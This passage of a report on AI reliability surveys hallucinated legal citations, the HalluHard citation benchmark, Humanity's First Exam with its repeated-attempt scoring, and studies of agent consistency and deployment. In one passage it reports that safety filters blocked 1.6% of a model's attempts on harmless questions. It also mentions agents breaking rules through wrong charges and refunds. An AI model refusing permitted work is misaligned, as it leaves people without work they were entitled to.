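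The database is even less useful for comparing models. Of the 587 American entries that involve lawyers, 466 don't identify the tool. Courts name ChatGPT most often, but it may also be the tool that lawyers use most. Another 885 American entries involve people who represent themselves.

### Are invented cases becoming rarer?

Charlotin recorded 462 cases involving hallucinations in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem in the courts because there are so few cases.

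Some of this decline will disappear as older decisions come to light, and the 117 in particular will rise. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 entries from before 2026. The database had only about 700 entries in January, so Charlotin must have added roughly a quarter of those 944 later.

The errors may also be becoming harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. A court clerk can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't contain a quotation.

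### Why citations are easy to invent

The full citation of the fake case was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)". It gives the parties, then the volume, series and page of the printed reports, then the court and the year. Citations of American appeal decisions in that series all follow this format, so a model trained on thousands of them can fill each position with something suitable, such as an airline for a claim about a flight.

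A model that hasn't stored a case's volume and page numbers can only guess them. Its guesses often mix real and false details. The fake *Varghese* opinion cited a 2008 appeals court decision called *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*. The Supreme Court did decide a case of that name, but in 1996, and it has nothing to do with bankruptcy.

Language models seem more likely to give a wrong answer when they know a little about a subject than when they know nothing. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 350 short questions, some about real but obscure papers and artworks and others about ones the researchers had made up. The models were more likely to decline questions about the made-up works and to guess about the real ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure real work leaves some traces in the training data, enough to encourage an answer but not enough to get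 it right.

The last condition is a reader who doesn't check, and LoDuca was typical. *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (Axios, 2026) reports that, in a study of service workers, the main reason for not checking AI output was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. The format of a citation also discourages checking, because readers take a volume and page number as a sign that the writer has seen the page.

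### A real case that does not support the claim

A citation can also be wrong when the case exists. The *Varghese* opinion cited *In re Rimstat*, a real decision about penalties for lawyers' misconduct, as authority on bankruptcy. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) reviews incidents up to December 2025 and lists invented citations as the most common type. Misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent.

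Legal research tools that search a database of real cases should prevent most invented citations, but they don't guarantee that a cited case supports the point. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested leading products of this kind in 2024, counting an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the rates they found as 17% to 33%. The products have changed since those tests, so the rates are out of date, but the risk remains. In April 2026 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, warned in a case involving a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel that errors remain possible even with tools from trusted legal companies.

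A newer test by the legal AI company Harvey covered whole briefs. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had since set aside, conceded points their client didn't need to concede, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. The cases they cited were real, so a program that only checks for fake ones would have missed these errors.

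Lawyers sometimes correct only the visible part of the error. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief. In Oregon, the lawyers in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* deleted fake cases but kept the statements that depended on them. The judge called this a cover-up, and the case led to the largest penalty for lawyers among the American entries, about $110,000.

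### Checking 950 conversations claim by claim

Court records show only the errors that somebody caught. Fan and colleagues built the HalluHard test to look for all of a model's errors. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each about law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about coding. A second language model plays the user and adds two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. The tested model's prompt includes an instruction to cite a source for every factual claim.

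A program then separates the answers on law, research and medicine into individual claims. It searches for each cited source, reads the full text where it can, and checks whether the source exists as cited and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. One model, for instance, said that SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge, and cited the paper that introduced it. The paper is real, but it requires answers that don't change over time.

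Coding answers rarely cite sources, so the program checks them for packages, functions and installation commands that don't exist. If it finds even one, the whole answer counts as a hallucination.

To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues ran 500 of the 950 questions and checked up to five claims per answer. The table shows the percentage of claims that were hallucinations or, for coding, the percentage of whole answers that were.

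| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

(GPT-5.2 used its reasoning mode.)

The 60% average counts true statements with bad references as hallucinations, so it is not the share of the model's statements that were false. The marking is strict, and a claim fails if its citation gives the wrong year or its source supports only part of it. The researchers also chose specialised questions, and without search the model had to cite papers and guidelines from memory.

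Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average rate, but the rate rose slightly for Claude on coding and for GPT-5.2 on law. Both increases could be due to chance.

### Search finds real sources more reliably than it reads them

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the source itself failed the check. Subtracting that from the total gives the share of claims whose source was genuine but didn't support them.

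| Model | Source missing or wrongly cited | Source genuine, claim unsupported | All hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

With search, both models cited far fewer sources that didn't exist. But GPT-5.2 attached unsupported claims to real sources almost as often as it did without search, partly because it cited more real sources. Among claims that cited a real source, the share that the source didn't support fell from about 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2, and from 74% to 24% for Claude.

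One reason may be that many research papers are available only as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. A model that sees only a title and a summary may guess what the rest of the paper contains. Claude cited more encyclopedia pages and GPT-5.2 more research papers, so some of Claude's advantage may come from choosing sources that are easier to read, though a scientist might still prefer the papers.

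According to Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, research tools that search databases of academic papers have largely eliminated invented references, but a general web search can pick up fake references that other people have already published.

### Later turns and longer reasoning

Errors became more common over the three turns in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes because each prompt contains the whole conversation so far. In the research conversations, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first answer appeared again later. Since most did not, repetition probably explains only part of the rise. Follow-up questions may also ask for finer detail, which is harder to get right.

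In coding, the trend was the opposite. Those conversations usually start with a broad request to build something and narrow to fixing one function, which leaves less room for invention. A long conversation is therefore not always riskier than a short one, but it probably is for a lawyer who keeps asking for more authorities on the same point. Starting a new conversation at least removes the earlier mistakes from the prompt.

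Turning reasoning on reduced GPT-5.2's hallucinations on the legal questions, but raising the effort did not reliably reduce them further. It hallucinated in 46.4% of claims with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. At higher effort both models wrote longer answers with more references, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

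These figures are from February 2026, and newer models should do better. With reasoning on in both, GPT-5.2 was already 11 percentage points below GPT-5, released four months earlier. A later re-test found that invented references had almost disappeared from new models' answers. The figures in the second column of the last table are more worrying, because search alone did little to reduce them for GPT-5.2.

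### What each check catches and what it costs

Hicks, who writes for the non-profit Free Law Project, matches each kind of legal error with a check that can find it. The table also lists the main drawback of each check.

| Error | Check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Look up the citation | Free, and quick |
| The case does not support the point | Read the case | Minutes or more per claim |
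| A court has since overturned the case | Use a citator, which tracks later decisions | Usually a paid subscription |
| The argument harms the client | Ask a lawyer who knows the client and the case | That lawyer's time |

The Free Law Project runs a free citation lookup on CourtListener. A person can enter one citation at a time, and developers can automatically check every citation in a brief against more than 18 million. The user still has to compare the case names, because an invented case can have a real case's citation. The volume and page that ChatGPT gave for *Varghese* lead to *J.D. v. Azar*. A failed search doesn't prove that a case is invented, because no database holds every decision. Schwartz told the court he had thought *Varghese* might be unpublished, but a lawyer who can't find a case shouldn't cite it, even if it might exist.

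Checking whether a source supports a claim takes much longer than checking that the source exists. Two postgraduates needed around ten hours to check about 120 claims from HalluHard's research answers, or roughly five minutes per claim. At that speed, checking a brief with 30 citations would take two and a half hours, which may be more time than the model saved. Confirming that the cases exist would take perhaps 15 minutes. Long judgments could take longer, although a lawyer who already knows the main cases would be faster.

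Software can do some of this reading. HalluHard's checking program agreed with the two postgraduates on 97% of decisions about whether a source existed as cited and 88% about whether it supported the claim. The postgraduates agreed with each other on about 93% of both kinds of decision. The searches for ten answers cost about 11 cents, plus the fees for the model that read the results. That is cheap enough to run on every draft, but a program that is wrong about one claim in eight would misjudge three or four citations in a brief of 30. It is better used to choose which cases a lawyer reads first than to replace the reading. The lawyer should read any case the argument depends on, even if the program has approved it.

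## Humanity's First Exam: easy questions asked again and again

Invented citations mostly come from questions about obscure sources, but models also fail questions that most people could answer in a minute. Kelly (2026) announced a Google test of such questions on 24 November in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert questions. Models answer each question several times, in several versions, and the main score counts only unbroken runs of correct answers.

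### Four versions of each question

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts in 136 families of four. The prompts in 79 families include a picture. One public question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The answer is four. Another is what colour the third letter of each word is on a multicoloured neon sign. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. The other three prompts in that family have new pictures and are about each word's second letter, the vowels, or each word's second consonant.

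The text questions cover skills such as reordering a string of characters, sorting a list and following a formatting rule. Some are well-known riddles with a detail changed, to test whether the model still gives the usual answer.

The researchers tested 18 models and gave each one every prompt six times, for a total of 3,264 attempts per model. The models could not search the web or run code. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each reply with the correct answer.

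### From six attempts to a score

Besides pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one does. With *c* successes in *n* attempts, the estimate of pass@k for one prompt is:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The estimate of pass^k is still C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

If a model gets a prompt right in five of six attempts, its pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. The six attempts can form 15 different groups of four. Every group contains at least one success, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five groups leave out the failed attempt, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%.

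| Successes in six attempts | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |

Raising 5/6 to the fourth power instead gives 48%, but with so few attempts this shortcut overstates pass^4 on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that the corresponding shortcut for pass@k is also biased.

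The right measure depends on whether anything checks the answers. Chen, Tworek and colleagues' code-writing model solved 28.8% of their problems with one attempt each, but 70.2% at least once in 100 attempts. The second figure is useful to a programmer whose automatic tests can pick out the working program. A company that sends customers the first answer needs to know pass^k instead, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

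Humanity's First Exam extends both measures to families of four prompts. Family pass^4 is the product of the four prompts' pass^4 values, which is the probability that all 16 attempts, four on each prompt, succeed. A model that is right six times out of six on each of three prompts and five times out of six on the fourth scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.33, or 33%. Family pass@4 is the probability that at least one of the 16 attempts succeeds. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two the family reliability gap.

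### One attempt and sixteen attempts

The table gives results for eight of the 18 models, each at the highest reasoning effort the researchers tested.

| Model | Single attempts right (pass@1) | Four out of four on a prompt (pass^4) | All 16 in a family (family pass^4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
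| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models get 96% to 98% of single attempts right but average 85.8% on the family measure. Small differences on single attempts become large ones on families. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on families. Part of this gap comes from Anthropic's safety filters, which blocked 1.6% of Claude's attempts. Counting those as correct would raise its family score to 67.4%, though a blocked attempt is still a failure for a company automating harmless work.

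The family reliability gap ranges from 7.6 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Kelly and colleagues are too generous to the models when they conclude from this gap that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks and mainly fail to use it consistently. Family pass@4 is close to 100% for all 18 models because a single success on any of four different questions is nearly enough to earn full marks. A model that always solved three prompts in a family and never solved the fourth would have a gap of 100 points, although it would be perfectly consistent.

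GPT-6.2 Astra comes close to that case. Its pass@4 on single prompts is 97.9% and its pass^4 is 97.5%, so on almost every prompt it was either always right or always wrong. About 11 prompts must account for most of its 73 wrong answers. Weaker models are less consistent. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall on the family measure comes from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and the other half from prompts it failed only some of the time.

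### The same prompts keep failing

If every attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The top five models average 85.8%, so their failures must be concentrated on certain questions.

Nearly all the bunching of Gemini 4 Carbon's failures happens within single prompts. If every attempt were independent, its single-attempt rate of 95.6% would give a family score of about 49%. Its measured pass^4 of 93.8% already reflects any bunching of failures on the same prompt, so if the four prompts in a family were independent of one another, the family score would be 0.938^4, or 77.4%. The actual score is 80.5%, so belonging to the same family adds only about three points.

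For each of the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, all the failures came from one prompt, and the model solved the other three every time. A company therefore can't assume that a model is safe on one input because it handles a very similar one.

Different models also tend to fail on the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three versions produced 11 wrong answers in total.

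This weakens a common safeguard, which is to ask several times and take the most frequent answer. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives a formula for how many independent votes *N* attempts are worth:

effective votes = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. If *ρ* is 0.3, eight attempts count as 8/3.1, or about 2.6, votes. The researchers tried to lower the correlation by telling the model to use a different strategy on each attempt, but this did not help.

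Polling several models can fail for the same reason. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Weak models probably also lowered the vote's accuracy.

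### Pictures, and what extra reasoning adds

Errors in visual perception account for about 73% of the wrong answers. The largest groups are misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). More than half of the counting errors were near misses, such as a total off by one. Partly hidden objects, like keys bunched on a ring, repeatedly caused errors.

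These labels come from Claude Fable 5.2, which was also one of the models in the test. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, classed 72% of the errors as visual and agreed with the first on the specific cause in 84% of cases. Pictures appear in 58% of the prompts, so some of this concentration reflects the make-up of the test. But the nine best models also scored lower on families with pictures (64% to 89%) than on text families (83% to 97%).

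More reasoning helps much less with pictures than with text. The table compares family scores at low effort and at the highest effort tested.

| Model and effort | Reasoning tokens per answer | Mathematics and symbols | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low | 29 | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 6,616 | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 14 | 57.2% | 83.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, extra high | 204 | 98.3% | 90.2% |

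At 50 tokens per second, Gemini 4 Carbon's extra reasoning would take more than two minutes per answer and gain about three points on vision, while GPT-6.2 Astra's would take about four seconds. The comparison is rough because companies count reasoning tokens differently, but it suggests that reliable answers to simple text questions don't have to be slow. Across the 18 models, extra effort raised the family score by an average of 28.5 points on questions about following constraints and 1.9 points on counting objects.

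A model that misreads a picture at the start may reason from the wrong description. Other tests suggest that counting is a particular weakness. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), models solved an average of only 16% of the counting questions, even with three attempts at each. In *DecoyCount* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), leading models got fewer than half the answers right. Their accuracy was 12 to 22 points higher when visual cues guided them to the intended way of counting. The cues often helped more when models had larger reasoning budgets, so extra reasoning did not replace knowing what to look for.

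Smaller models also sometimes made mistakes when carrying out simple text procedures. In 42 of 132 such failures, the model worked out the right result but then wrote a different final answer. A program that reads only the last line would pass along the wrong answer.

### Questions chosen to make models fail

The test's main limitation is how its authors chose the questions. They began with mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions of the same types. Each question had to be simple and relatable, and it had to be shocking to see a model get it wrong. They kept a question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The other versions had to pass a similar filter with seven models.

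GPT-6.2 Astra's failure rate of 2.2% therefore applies to questions that passed the filter, not to simple questions in general. If only one everyday question in 50 would have passed, and the model never failed on the other 49, it would fail on about 0.04% of everyday questions, or one in 2,300. Nobody has measured what proportion of everyday questions would pass.

The filter was less unfair to the newest models than to those used for filtering, because 16 of the 18 models tested came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. However, the researchers used answers from some of the tested models to check the questions and decide which spare version to drop from each family. Where several versions were sound, they dropped the easiest, which probably lowered scores a little.

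When every model fails a prompt, the answer key may be wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found that such mistakes were common enough in older tests to hide real failures. When they corrected questions from fifteen tests, leading models still failed some elementary arithmetic problems. Kelly and colleagues removed 115 of 251 families after an audit for ambiguity, wrong answers and unfaithful variants. A later check by Claude Fable 5.2 found that only 3% of the answers marked wrong might be defensible. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra lost marks equivalent to only about ten families, so two faulty questions could account for a fifth of its shortfall.

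Versions within a family also sometimes differ in difficulty. For example, finding the second consonant in a word takes one more step than finding the second letter. The difference seems small on average, since the 12 best models' pass^4 scores on the original questions and on the variants differed by at most 4.5 points.

The ban on tools matters more for text than for pictures. A few lines of code can sort a list, reverse a string or add up prices without error, and many chatbots can write and run such code. Cropping or enlarging a picture with software might help too, but Zhang and colleagues found that agentic methods often widened the gap between guided and unguided counting. Most of the exam's pictures are AI-generated, so results on scanned forms or warehouse photographs could differ.

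### What people scored

Four people independently answered the original question in each family, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. They were right 90.8% of the time, and only the six or so weakest models in the test had a lower single-attempt rate. The 90.8% slightly overstates human accuracy because the researchers removed any family whose original question fewer than three of the four people had solved, so the score could not fall below 75%. On all 315 candidate questions, people were right 80.3% of the time.

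Most of the human errors were slips. Three of the four people left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence, and three named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. A calculator or character counter would have prevented some of these mistakes, just as code would have prevented some of the models' mistakes.

The test has no human score on its main measure, because each person answered each question once and saw none of the variants. If people's errors were independent, someone with a 90.8% success rate would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. People might do better or worse than that, since they learn from similar questions but also get bored. The results therefore don't show that people are more reliable than the best models at this kind of work.

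The results show that people and models find different things difficult. On the candidate questions, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematics and symbols (76%). The 18 models did the reverse on the final questions, scoring 98% on mathematics and symbols and 83% on vision. Questions that all four people solved were no easier for the models than those that one person missed. A supervisor therefore cannot judge which inputs are risky for a model from how hard they look.

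### Repeating a simple step thousands of times

Suppose a company uses a model to read the totals on 10,000 photographed receipts a day, and the model misreads 1% of them. If the errors were random, the company could have the model read each receipt twice and send any disagreements to a clerk. Both readings would be wrong on only about one receipt a day. But if the model tends to misread particular receipts, such as those with a stamp across the total, the two readings will usually give the same wrong figure, and nearly 100 errors a day will go undetected.

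Voting can work extremely well when errors really are independent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits a long task into small steps and keeps sampling answers to each step until one leads by *k* votes. If each vote is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, then:

chance of choosing wrongly = 1 / (1 + (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*k*)

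If each vote is right with probability *p* = 0.9 and an answer needs a lead of eight votes to win, the chance of a wrong choice is about one in 43 million. A million steps would then all be right about 98% of the time. But if the model gives the same wrong answer to one step 90% of the time, voting makes the error almost certain. Humanity's First Exam suggests that the best models get some steps wrong in this way, even among tasks that look trivial.

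Such steps are hard to find by testing a small sample. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) ran models on arithmetic problems built from templates, changing details such as names and numbers, and found that a small subset of these values caused most of the failures. A company's trial of a few hundred cases might include none of them. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. To establish a rate below one in 10,000, a company would need to test 30,000 different inputs with no failures. Running 100 inputs 300 times each would not be enough, because it would reveal almost nothing about other inputs.

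For steps that follow exact rules, the company can avoid most of this by having the model write a program once, checking it, and then running it instead of calling the model each time. This doesn't work for reading receipts, so there the company could check the figures against an independent record, such as the card payment, and send a clerk the photographs in which part of the total is covered.

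## Agents at work: repeatability, warning signs and what companies deploy

Reading the total on a receipt takes one step, but an agent that handles airline refunds has to look up the booking, apply the rules and move money, and its mistakes may be hard to reverse. A company that wants to leave such an agent unattended needs to know its average success rate, whether it will handle the same request the same way tomorrow, and whether anything will warn staff when it is likely to fail.

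### Four kinds of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured these separately. They took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people, and devised twelve metrics for them. The table gives one metric for each dimension.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a metric |
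|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way | (2*p* − 1)², averaged over the tasks |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with changed conditions | Accuracy with reworded instructions / ordinary accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches results | 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)² |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity |

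Here *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed, *c* is the agent's stated confidence from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If an agent books the right flight 80% of the time from the original instructions and 72% of the time from reworded ones, its robustness is 0.9. If it states 90% confidence, (*c* − *y*)² is 0.81 when it fails and 0.01 when it succeeds.

A violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that breaks minor rules in 16% of tasks can therefore get the same safety score, 0.96, as one that does serious harm in 4%, though most companies would regard the two very differently.

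The consistency formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half:

1 − *p*(1 − *p*)/0.25 = (2*p* − 1)²

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a task scores 0.8², or 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. One that always fails scores 1, because its results never vary. Among agents with 60% accuracy over ten tasks, one that always solves the same six scores 1, while one that solves each task 60% of the time scores 0.04. The metric therefore gives higher scores when failures are concentrated in particular tasks, which makes them easier to manage.

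The metric can also fall when an agent improves. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its score drops from 0.64 to 0. With only five runs of each task, as in this study, the estimate is also too high on average. An agent with an even chance of success on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0, because four or five of the runs sometimes give the same result by chance.

### Two years of releases

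Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web research, files and multi-step reasoning. In the airline tasks, the agent deals with a simulated customer and has to leave the booking database in the right state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24, so each task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points.

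They set the models' randomness to zero where the developer allowed it. Some variation remained, due to factors such as rounding differences in the hardware. Agents that run with ordinary settings may vary more.

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended. Outcome consistency and discrimination stood out as weaknesses. Consistency remained low, and larger models were often less consistent than small ones, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task. Discrimination measures whether an agent states higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. It generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

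Calibration improved much more, especially in Anthropic's models, but good calibration alone doesn't show which tasks an agent will fail.

Recent models also broke fewer rules, according to GPT-4o, which judged the violations. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

In the robustness tests, most models coped well with broken tools, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded the instructions with the typos and abbreviations that real users produce. The tool test was easy. The software made 20% of tool calls fail, then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive retries. If it ran as the published code describes, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) reached the agent as failures.

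The first version of the study, from February 2026, covered 14 models. Adding newer models for the final version did not change the conclusion. GPT-5.5 has accuracies of 62.8% and 79.5% on the two benchmarks and overall reliability of 0.79 and 0.89, according to *Agent*, Princeton University's page of results for the model. Its robustness is close to the maximum on both, at 0.95 and 0.97, but its consistency is lower, at 0.61 and 0.84.

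GPT-5.5's stated confidence predicted its success on individual tasks little better than its average success rate would have. It scored 0.80 for predictability on the first benchmark and 0.84 on the second. If it had ignored the task and always stated its average success rate *a* as its confidence, it would have scored 1 − *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.77 on the first and 0.84 on the second.

These results don't cover models released since the summer. GPT-6.2 Astra was almost perfectly consistent on the elementary questions in Humanity's First Exam, so it may also be more consistent as an agent.

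### Is the overall score arbitrary?

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. This equal weighting seems hard to justify, since an auditor may want an agent to take the same steps every time, while someone using one to brainstorm wants variety.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choices are partly subjective. They use equal weights as a default, and advise users to change them or look at the individual metrics. They leave safety out of the average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would get a good score. In *New Paper*, a post introducing the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan add that they chose the metrics before running the experiments, so the results could not influence the choice.

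This is a good answer to the suspicion that they picked metrics to get a gloomy result, but it does less to justify comparing the average with accuracy. Most models already score close to 1 for two of the three kinds of robustness, so a large part of the average can barely rise. If consistency alone rose by 0.15, the average would rise by only 0.05. The overall score therefore probably exaggerates how far reliability lags, and the findings on consistency and discrimination are better evidence.

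Another objection is that agents will become reliable once they are accurate enough. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true at 100% accuracy, but lower accuracy also guarantees some consistency. If average accuracy *a* is above one half, outcome consistency is at least (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.81 at 95%.

They reply that high-stakes work without supervision would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. Even at 99.9%, an agent that handled 10,000 refunds a day would get ten wrong. They concede that reliability may be improving quickly in absolute terms, and that it would reach 100% in about three years if the trend continued in a straight line. But they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

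### Confidence on a benchmark that agents have solved

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. According to Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for agents, the benchmark is solved. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with a new scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) and after people corrected some grading errors.

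In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) kept using the benchmark. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts to the answer in 20, and built a corrected version with 39 tasks. The best agent solved all 39, and the next four solved 38 each. Even on this version, the scaffold made a large difference. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks with one scaffold and 51% with another.

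They then ran five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five more times on each task and asked the agent for its confidence at the end of each run. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but stated an average confidence of 32.1%. No model's stated confidence distinguished its successes from its failures better than chance.

The agents' stated confidence tracked the number of errors their commands had produced, but that number had no relation to whether the run succeeded. This makes sense because an agent may hit several errors while installing old software, fix them all and still get the right result.

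Each agent's 195 runs would have included only about 14 failures, probably on a few tasks, so the test could have missed a weak signal. A company could correct the average by adding 61 points to every confidence figure, but the runs would stay in the same order. Sending the least confident fifth of them to a person would then catch about a fifth of the failures, no better than picking runs at random. The correction might not suit other work either, because most agents on τ-bench were overconfident.

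An agent that can't flag its own failures may still be very useful to someone who can check the result. In a small randomised experiment, Nadgir and colleagues had people reproduce 20 papers with or without an agent. Those with an agent took less than half as long. That probably understates the time saved, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent reached the three-hour limit before the work was finished.

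### Short runs and human checks

Most organisations that use agents also keep people closely involved. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, including 86 whose systems were in use or in a pilot. (This is a different Pan from the one behind the live-clock games.) They collected the answers between April and November 2025 and first published the results that December. Every survey question was optional, so some figures rest on few replies.

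| Deployed agents | Share | Number of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Take at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 |
| Take fewer than five steps | 47% | 60 |
| Serve people, not other software | 92.5% | 67 |
| Have people check the output | 74% | 31 |
| Have another model judge the output | 52% | 31 |
| Can take minutes or longer to respond | 66% | 53 |

Short runs leave less room for errors to build up. Sixteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed also fixed the order of the work in advance. One AI agent used in insurance always looks up a patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Six teams let their agents read data but not change anything. An engineer, for example, receives a diagnosis and a suggested repair from the agent and decides whether to carry it out.

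Some teams have a second model score each answer and send the low-scoring ones to experts. They also check a random sample of the high-scoring ones, because otherwise they could not tell whether the scores reflect the quality of the answers.

Human checking can also be slow to reveal errors. The insurance team may learn of one only when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval. Three-quarters of the teams interviewed had no benchmark of their own, often because clients' needs differ or because building a set of test cases takes experts months.

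Switching models can also make an agent's behaviour inconsistent, which researchers won't see by running the same model five times. Teams adjust their prompts and tools to a particular model, and these can stop working with a newer, more capable one. Some teams therefore keep the old model running alongside its replacement.

Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the biggest difficulty in developing agents. Their interviews support this better than their survey, in which 38% of 29 respondents ranked "core technical performance" as their main challenge. That category also includes speed and the ability to serve more users.

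### Does delay matter so little?

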